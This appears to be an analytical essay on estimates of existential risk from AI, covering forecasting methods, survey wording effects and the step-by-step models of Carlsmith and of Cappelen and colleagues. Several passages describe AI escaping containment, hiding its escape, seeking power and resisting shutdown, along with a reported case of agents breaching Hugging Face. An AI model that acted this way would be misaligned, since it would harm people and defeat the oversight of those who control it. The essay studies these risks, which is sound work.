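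A tested theory can make up for missing precedents. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. For AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern AI, and no comparable theory exists.

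The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's track record. Superforecasters have earned some trust about elections and wars because their short-range forecasts have measured up as accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this skill carries over to AI risk, since we wouldn't believe a brilliant election forecaster who announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year. They add that we can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

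To show this, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. If ε is that minimum, 0.01, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only a fraction ε of events. With a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the first forecaster scores about ε better on each of those events, or ε² better averaged over all events. Differences in the average score due to luck shrink only as 1/√N, where N is the number of forecasts, so N must be around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, for a gap of ε² to stand out. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, N must be around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

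This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to have shown they can tell a probability of 1% from one in a million. It is weaker against an estimate of 10%. A forecaster who gave 10% to each of 200 events whose true probability was 1% would expect about 20 of them to happen and see about 2. Nobody has 200 events comparable to the one Hubinger puts at 10%, so the case against that estimate has to rest mainly on the objection about reference classes.

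Numbers may not show how worried someone is. Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply that label only to someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They say experts put precise numbers on vague fears, and policymakers then interpret those numbers as vague fears again.

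Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar verdict in the L.A. Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He says that predictions of extinction are "better understood as prophecies", because each involves critical, untestable assumptions about events. He and his colleagues had examined several routes to extinction and concluded that they couldn't rule it out, which is a weaker claim than the headline's.

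### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to give a probability still has to choose a policy. Suppose a restriction would halve the risk of a catastrophe but do one-hundredth as much harm as the catastrophe itself. By the earlier rule, the restriction is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. A government that rejects it as too harmful is acting as though the risk is lower than that, even if it has never given a figure.

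Narayanan and Kapoor face a version of this problem too. They urge governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. That is a judgement about probabilities, so it also needs evidence. They could appeal to the burden of proof, which they place on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That may be the right rule for most technologies, but governments sometimes quarantine travellers who are probably healthy, because waiting for proof would defeat the purpose. Whether the rule suits AI depends largely on whether we would get clear evidence of danger while there was still time to act.

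Their positive advice is easier to accept. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. But when a policy is expensive and worthwhile only if the risk is high, as a long pause in development might be, someone has to judge whether the risk is high enough to justify it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object that P(doom) estimates have too little support to justify laws. In notes for the podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host of Doom Debates accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, in which a probability is a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence arrives. This criticism mostly doesn't address their objection.

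A range can convey uncertainty more accurately than a single number. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but stressed that averages mislead when the probabilities behind them are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and you think each step's probability is equally likely to be 90% or 1%. This gives four equally likely cases, with overall risks of 81%, 0.9%, 0.9% and 0.01%. The average is about 21%, but in three of the four cases the risk is below 1%.

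A government that had to decide today and wanted to minimise expected losses would still use the 21%. But it would gain a great deal by finding out which case it was in, because if research could settle the probability of just one step, the estimate would either rise to about 41% or fall below 0.5%.

Forecasts of nearer events can help with that. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at the prediction site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who keeps making accurate predictions about AI progress, and that they work well alongside scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting milestones, but they warn that making a question precise enough to score can make it less relevant. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence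 before 2040, but the question defined this by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it mattered little for policy.

Even a crude P(doom) can help start a conversation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes asking employees of AI companies for theirs. The answer would guide what to discuss next, with the basic arguments for someone who says less than 1% and practical choices for someone who says 80%. The paper finds the number of little use between people who already know the arguments, and suggests that anyone below 1% is probably unfamiliar with them or perhaps "dumb in some ways". This attitude lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that a high P(doom) has become a way to signal group membership.

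The lack of a reliable number doesn't make the risk small either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe present systems, not the future ones people fear. Nielsen compares the situation with early climate science. At the start of the twentieth century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström disagreed about whether carbon dioxide could warm the planet because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, but carbon dioxide had been trapping heat all along. Nielsen doubts that research on superintelligence can catch up in the same way, since a system far more intelligent than people may act in ways they can't predict.

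### Could anything prove the prediction wrong?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's more basic objection is that arguments for extinction by AI contain no testable predictions and amount to religious speculation. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, compared his reasoning with Yudkowsky's in a study of long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break guests' arguments into premises and find where opposing arguments conflict. Across the debate on existential risk, about two-thirds of the underlying conflicts were about forecasts or causes, and only 11% were about values.

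Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about what counts as a scientific claim. In Yudkowsky's scenario, companies train AI on computers connected to the internet. A system that understands its situation finds security flaws, copies itself to less closely watched machines, hides its escape, and improves itself until it can kill everyone. Andreessen thinks this kind of story contradicts itself, since it requires an AI capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule leads it astray. Koçak and colleagues, whose method doesn't judge who is right, trace the disagreement to whether such arguments have testable content and whether the escape story is coherent.

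Andreessen is partly wrong about testability. Researchers can check whether systems deceive their operators, find security flaws or get out of containment. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Big Technology describes hundreds of them coordinating to exploit its security gaps. This is some evidence that the early steps in Yudkowsky's story are possible, but it is weaker because OpenAI had deliberately disabled guardrails that would have prevented the attack, as the L.A. Times column points out. We can also learn very little from it about whether an escaped system could improve itself until it could kill everyone.

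Yudkowsky and Soares's title is also falsifiable, since it would be wrong if someone built superintelligence by present methods and people survived. But nobody who takes the claim seriously would want to run that test, and a critic can fairly ask what evidence short of it would make them less confident.

Weaker claims are harder to refute. If we are all alive in 2031, that won't show that AI couldn't have killed us by 2030. A good outcome is also only weak evidence against a forecast of 10%. Suppose you find two forecasters equally credible, and one puts the risk over the next decade at 10% while the other puts it at 0.1%. They gave survival probabilities of 90% and 99.9%, so if we survive the decade, you should favour the lower forecast by only about 53 to 47.

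Extinction would be much more informative than survival, but nobody would be left to learn from it. People can only score forecasts on this question if humanity has survived, so the forecaster with the lowest estimate will always have the best score, even if the true risk was 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that cautious forecasters will instead err on the high side, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. That may be true of rare disasters that leave survivors, but nobody can impose the penalty after extinction. Betting fails for a similar reason, since anyone who bets on extinction can never collect.

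Researchers have tried to avoid the problem with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It assumes that if everyone works hard at the question, the truth is the best guide to other people's answers. It performed as well as ordinary scoring in forecasts of the effects of Covid policies, and the Forecasting Research Institute used it in a 2022 tournament on existential risks. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for extinction caused by AI, where extra effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. The institute has also published the tournament's median answers, so future participants could predict one another's forecasts fairly well by slightly adjusting those figures. Their estimates might then converge even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

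## How survey answers change with the wording

A question passes the stability test if it gets the same answer in every equivalent wording. Researchers can check this by randomly assigning people different wordings of a question, as they have in several surveys of AI risk. Some answers barely changed, one forecast date moved by decades, and one estimate of extinction risk changed by a factor of 750,000.

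### Four questions about the end of humanity

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before to take a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part.

Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction. The general question was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second question had the same outcome, but the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a time limit of 100 years to the general question.

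Almost everyone also answered a question with a different structure. Respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
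| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad effects, assuming machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

The 100-year figure is slightly below the general one, as it should be, since anything that happens within 100 years also happens at some time. The loss-of-control figure is higher than the general one, which is inconsistent. If people lose control of AI and it wipes them out, then AI advances have caused extinction, so every case that fits the narrower question also fits the general one. The general question also covers other cases, such as a war fought with weapons that AI designed, so the narrower event can't be more probable.

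The 3.2-point difference between the two means is unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error is about 1.2 points with samples of this size. The means were in the same order in AI Impacts' much smaller 2022 survey, at 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances in general.

In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman found this kind of error among professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave a figure more than three times as high, even though its event also required an invasion. An invasion supplies a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to imagine. Mentioning "human inability to control" AI may make extinction easier to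 imagine in the same way.

The wording may also have changed what some respondents thought they were estimating. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" can sound like an established fact. Respondents who read it that way would have estimated the chance of extinction given that nobody can control the systems, which could easily be higher than the overall chance. The survey can't separate this misreading from the effect of naming a vivid cause.

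The last row of the table shows a bigger discrepancy, at least in the means. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, against 16.2% for the general wording, although the same pool of people answered both questions. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because assuming that machines outperform people at everything shouldn't lower the chance of disaster, and "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction. One likely reason for the gap is that the "extremely bad" question made people divide 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes, so a higher figure for catastrophe meant a lower one for the other outcomes. A question about extinction alone doesn't show respondents the alternatives.

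AI Impacts stresses that the medians are all 5% or 10%, which is close enough for many purposes. These medians show that the typical researcher doesn't consider the risk negligible. But someone quoting a mean can choose a figure anywhere from 9% to 19%, all from one survey in one month.

None of these questions asked about extinction alone. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, lists this among their weaknesses in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low, because some commented that they had other outcomes in mind. A headline that reports a "5% chance of extinction" therefore goes beyond the data.

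### Asking for a year or a probability

The same survey asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

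Some people were given a number of years and estimated the probability that such machines would be feasible by then, while others were given a probability and estimated the number of years. A person with settled beliefs would draw the same curve of probability over time either way. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 34 years (2057, counting from 2023) for people who had estimated probabilities, and after 17 years (2040) for people who had estimated years. Estimating probabilities also led to later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight, which produces their published date of 2047.

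Asking about machines doing every occupation instead of every task made an even larger difference, moving the 50% date from 2047 to 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

The two questions weren't perfectly matched. Only the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the one about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would be among the last to take. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have thought about when machines would actually replace surgeons, although the question asked only about feasibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal version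 of the study, also extrapolates from how far respondents said their own field had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. The median from this method was 19 years.

This affects the question of extinction because many arguments that AI could cause it start with machines that can outperform people. Such machines have better than even odds of being feasible by 2050 according to the answer about tasks, but don't reach even odds until 2116 according to the answer about occupations.

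### Percentages and odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent months estimating the likelihood of threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the tournament and a survey of college graduates who hadn't taken part in it. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of AI extinction was 5% when they answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when a separate group answered in odds, by filling in the number in "1 in X".

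AI Impacts points out that people who answered in odds also saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. They rated the end of humanity about 50 times less likely than being killed by lightning. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the drop came from the examples and how much from answering in odds.

Either way, the two groups probably weren't both reporting opinions they already had. Few people have ever needed to distinguish one in a thousand from one in ten million. Someone typing a percentage tends to think in whole numbers, and 5 seems suitably small, while someone who has just read about lightning thinks of odds of one in hundreds of thousands. Each group may have formed its answer on the spot, based on the question's format and examples.

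Karger and colleagues didn't test the effect on experts or superforecasters, so it would be wrong to divide the researchers' 5% by 750,000. Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect might occur to some degree among their respondents, though they expect training in mathematics to reduce it. In her FAQ, Grace adds that a person who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and these answers can't all be tiny probabilities entered wrongly. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't. If seeing a few examples of rare events were enough to correct the mistake, you would expect their figures to be much lower.

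These are good arguments against the idea that people who answer 5% mean one in a million, but weaker ones against the worry that many researchers have no stable figure to report. AI Impacts' own results on timing show that mathematically trained researchers can give answers that differ by a factor of two when the format changes. Giving half of the next sample the odds version, with and without the lightning example, would show how far the effect extends to experts.

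### What the sceptics and the worried agree about

In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. The study, by Rosenberg and colleagues, defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse below fixed levels of population or output. The table compares its main result with the answers to two questions that used looser definitions.

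| Outcome | Median, worried | Median, sceptical | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 points | 167 |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 points | 32 |
| A wider set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 |

The two groups seem far apart on the chance of existential catastrophe this century. They nearly agree when the question covers a thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes. The sceptics then put the chance at 30%, which is higher than most people would expect from an optimist.

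How much of the dispute was about timing and definition depends on how you measure the gap between the two groups. The gap halves in percentage points, but the ratio of their estimates falls from 167 to 1.3, so by that measure it nearly disappears. If a policy is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5%, the groups' estimates are on opposite sides of that threshold for the question about 2100, but on the same side for the one about the next millennium.

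The institute changed the period and the definition together, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more. But the groups' answers stay far apart when the question also covers mass death by 2100, so most of the agreement must come from the extra nine centuries, from outcomes milder than mass death, or from both.

People can also give similar answers to a broad question while having different outcomes in mind. If we count existential catastrophe by 2100 as one of the outcomes the broad question covers, it makes up about half of the worried participants' 40% and almost none of the sceptics' 30%. Medians don't subtract exactly, but the difference is far too large for that to matter. A sceptic might be thinking of people drifting into misery or irrelevance over several hundred years, while a worried participant is thinking of a takeover in the 2040s, and they would want very different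 things from a government today.

So the two sides really do disagree about this century, and eight weeks of reading and argument moved neither far. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to basic differences in outlook, such as how readily a person expects the world to change drastically, rather than to either side having missed the other's arguments.

A more recent newspaper survey had a similar result. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. The question specified the date and partly specified the outcome, but the answers still differed. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80%, others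 called it low, and some said nobody knows enough to give a figure.

### Surveys published in 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general wording was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three extinction questions, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

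The median answer doubled in a year, but this exaggerates the change, because the mean rose by only about two points. Researchers like round numbers, so many answer 5% or 10% and few answer 7%. If the share answering 10% or more goes from just under half to just over half, the median can jump from 5% to 10% even though few people have changed their minds. In 2023 that share was already between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording.

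The answers still vary widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to defer to.

The gap between the answers about tasks and jobs also remains. The date by which respondents saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task moved earlier, to 2042, but the date for every occupation was 2098, 56 years later. AI Impacts still can't explain the difference. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, which is a long time in this field.

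Other surveys use alarming words for events much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds. They judged that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 if business continued as usual. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost in 2005. A person could therefore consistently give this answer and also put the chance of extinction at any time at 5% or 10%, though the first answer sounds far more pessimistic.

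The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly asks the same experts for forecasts. *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post, reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society.

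A commenter replied that the post had seriously misreported the result. Panel members were forecasting a vote: what percentage of them would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Suppose every expert is certain that 2030 will be a borderline case, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid while the rest call it something else. They would all answer 23%, even though none of them assigns a 23% probability to the rapid scenario. The share of the vote equals the probability only if the experts will all vote the same way once they see what happened.

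The scenarios are also hard to judge because each combines several achievements. AI might outperform every software engineer by 2030 but still write dull novels, and an expert who expects this has to guess which description the others will find closer. Someone who expects AI to stall completely can only choose "slow", which includes a good deal of progress.

The same panel also asks questions that are much easier to interpret. Portfolio cites the panel's estimate that generative AI could assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with the public's median estimate of 10%. A statistical office can at least try to count working hours, but we can infer very little from the answers about whether humanity will survive.

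### Who answers, and what the question suggests

Critics of AI Impacts' surveys make two main complaints, one about who responds and one about what the questions suggest to respondents.

Only 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% did in 2024. If people who worry about AI are more willing to reply, the results will exaggerate the field's concern. Some samples clearly have this problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, one of whom compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. The non-profit that made the videos found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative. Leaders in AI safety, who chose their work partly because they are worried, gave a median of 25% in a 2026 survey.

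AI Impacts did a lot to keep people's views on AI risk from affecting who answered its survey. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and it offered $50 for taking part. About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. The best evidence against such a bias comes from researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median answer was also 5%, and fear of AI probably didn't draw them to the survey.

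Some of the known response biases would lower the risk estimates rather than raise them. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond gave higher risks. Women were also less likely to respond, but they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad.

Grace concludes that only a massive bias in who responds could have produced the result, and that this is very unlikely. That is right about the broad finding that many researchers take the risk seriously, but a smaller bias could change the exact median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of nonrespondents would have said the same, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5%. A ten-point difference between people who answer surveys and people who ignore them wouldn't be surprising. It would lower the median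 a little, but many researchers would still be worried.

The most worrying gap in the sample may be among people who work on the most advanced systems. Portfolio notes that leading AI companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. Nobody has shown in which direction this biases the results.

When an official-looking survey asks about a danger, the question itself can make the danger seem more plausible, whatever the topic. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking researchers for a probability of extinction in itself promotes the idea. An open question produces very different answers. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2025, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own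 words.

This is consistent with AI Impacts' results. You can believe your house has a 5% chance of flooding and still name your job as your biggest worry. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% of researchers said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. But the contrast shows that most researchers don't bring up extinction unless asked.

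Some respondents may not know the argument they are being asked to assess. Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts also tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek them out. Either way, two experts who read the same sentence about losing control of AI may have different scenarios in mind.

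Grace responds to the wider objection by saying that governments act on guesses about AI anyway, so she would rather hear guesses from thousands of informed people. She says readers should treat the figures as rough estimates and a reason to investigate further.

A published survey figure can also influence later answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the question in AI Impacts' general wording. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the human researchers in 2023, the same range ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their agreement therefore may not reflect an emerging consensus.

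More expensive models gave higher estimates of the risk, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, which Kauk treats as a sign that the figure isn't fixed. When asked to pick a cause, the models chose loss of control 88% of the time. Kauk used only one wording of the main question, so the results don't show whether the models would also make the researchers' mistake of rating extinction through loss of control as more likely than extinction from AI in general.

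## Asking how it would happen

Gary Marcus complained that nobody explains how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting control to killing everyone. An explanation that lists the steps is easier to criticize than a 10% answer to "Will AI destroy us?", because a critic can say which step fails instead of doing little more than offering another number.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) avoid presupposing disaster by asking under what conditions AI could contribute to extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, and why safeguards and attempts at recovery might fail. They look for failure modes and don't estimate a probability. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. If an AI system breaks into a company's computers, for example, that doesn't show that the damage would spread, that people would be unable to stop it, or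 that survivors couldn't rebuild.

"How?" can mean why AI systems would come to work against people, or what physical means they could use to kill everyone. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a leading answer to the first question. A team at RAND has studied the physical means.

### Six steps to a catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems, which we can call strategic systems, also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith fears that people will build them, that some will seek power nobody meant them to have, and that humanity will permanently lose power to them. Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps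 above it having happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
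| The problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith most doubts the two steps he puts at 40%. Developers train systems to behave well on some measure, without directly choosing or understanding the systems' objectives, so he expects a completely safe strategic system to be very hard to build. But a developer may only need a system that won't seek power in the situations it meets, and testing should expose many unsafe systems before anyone deploys them. He also sees a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and the loss of the whole world. A serious accident could lead to recalls, new laws and bans, just as nuclear accidents helped turn the United States away from nuclear power.

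In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate steps. If he had raised each of the first five probabilities by only 15% of its value, so that 40% became 46% and 80% became 92%, the product would have doubled to 10.3%. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own numbers. Someone in 2026 who is certain that strategic systems are feasible and that companies have strong incentives to build them can replace his 65% and 80% with 100%. If his other figures stay the same, the overall estimate is 9.9%.

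None of these results is the total risk from AI. Carlsmith leaves out people who use AI to do harm, as well as misaligned systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his steps.

### Four ways to survive

A commenter on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 means 95% confidence that there won't be one, and called this "an awful lot of confidence". The commenter thought we should expect catastrophe unless something surprising prevented it. If that is right, the people who expect us to survive are the ones who need to explain why.

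Cappelen and colleagues start with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity is still here in a few thousand years, at least one premise was false. They describe two ways each premise could fail, and call the four resulting scenarios "survival stories".

In a technical plateau, AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy us because the science is too hard. Intelligence may be a set of abilities rather than a single quantity, and larger language models may never learn to plan well. But millions of systems at roughly human level could be dangerous enough if they ran much of the economy and many of the weapons. Researchers who are stuck on a problem for 30 years may also solve it within 3,000. People who expect this plateau can stop worrying about takeover and work on lesser harms, such as misinformation.

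A cultural plateau is a lasting worldwide ban on making AI more capable. The obstacles are disagreement about the danger, the large profits powerful AI would bring, and the fact that a country that stops is still exposed to the risks its rivals take. An accident might change people's minds, as the Hindenburg disaster did about airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and those deaths haven't led to a ban on driving.

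Cappelen and colleagues therefore recommend preparing to turn accidents into bans. This has the uncomfortable implication that preventing an accident can make a later catastrophe more likely, because the accident might have led to a ban. Suppose that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city, so nobody sees the need for a ban. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that we should allow such accidents, because any one of them would certainly do harm and might do little to bring about a ban.

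If alignment succeeds, AI becomes extremely powerful but its goals give it no reason to destroy us. It needn't be benevolent, since a system that cared only about mathematics might leave us alone. But companies want AI workers that serve the company's interests against other people's, and nearly any goal takes energy and computing power that humans also want. If an indifferent system left for space, its makers would try again to build one they could use. We could make this story more likely by researching AI goals and perhaps by giving AI systems rights, so that they have less reason to fight us.

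Oversight means that dangerous systems exist but people reliably detect them and switch them off. Even small risks add up over time. For a 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years at a constant level of risk, humanity would have to keep the risk below about 1 in 28,000 a year. If the risk instead started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, we would have about an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety would improve so steadily, because new abilities would sometimes outpace the safeguards and developers would use any gain in safety to build more powerful systems. Oversight also requires better tools for monitoring and disabling AI, which could undermine attempts to treat AI systems as partners.

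AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail, so

P(doom) = (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c) × (1 − d),

where a, b, c and d are the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary forecasters.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
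|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story and by a factor of 6,561 on the probability of doom. The paper mistakenly applies the larger figure to their chances of survival, which are 99.99% and 34%, a factor of about three.

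Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable and put the chance of doom at 5% or more. They argue that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must give alignment and oversight a combined 75% to keep doom below 5%, which they think takes a good deal of confidence. Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, originally gave about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe if strategic systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them, but that estimate only runs to 2070. The 75% is demanding because it has to hold for thousands of years. This difference in time span also means that the moderate optimist's 6.25% doesn't confirm Carlsmith's similar figure of 5%.

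### How the list of steps affects the number

Both calculations multiply the probabilities of steps that must all happen before a catastrophe. Whenever one of Carlsmith's steps fails, we get a survival story, so arguing from survival stories instead adds no evidence. But it does change the sceptic's task. A sceptic can answer Carlsmith by calling his weakest step speculative, whereas Cappelen and colleagues deliberately put the burden of proof on the sceptic, who must say which survival story is likely and why. This is fair to anyone who confidently expects survival, since a lasting ban or perfect oversight is speculative too, but it is less fair to someone who doesn't know what will happen.

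Putting every step at 50% because you have no idea how likely it is doesn't give a neutral number either, since the result depends on how many steps there are. The two premises that Cappelen and colleagues start with would give a 25% chance of doom, their four stories 6.25%, and Carlsmith's six steps 1.6%.

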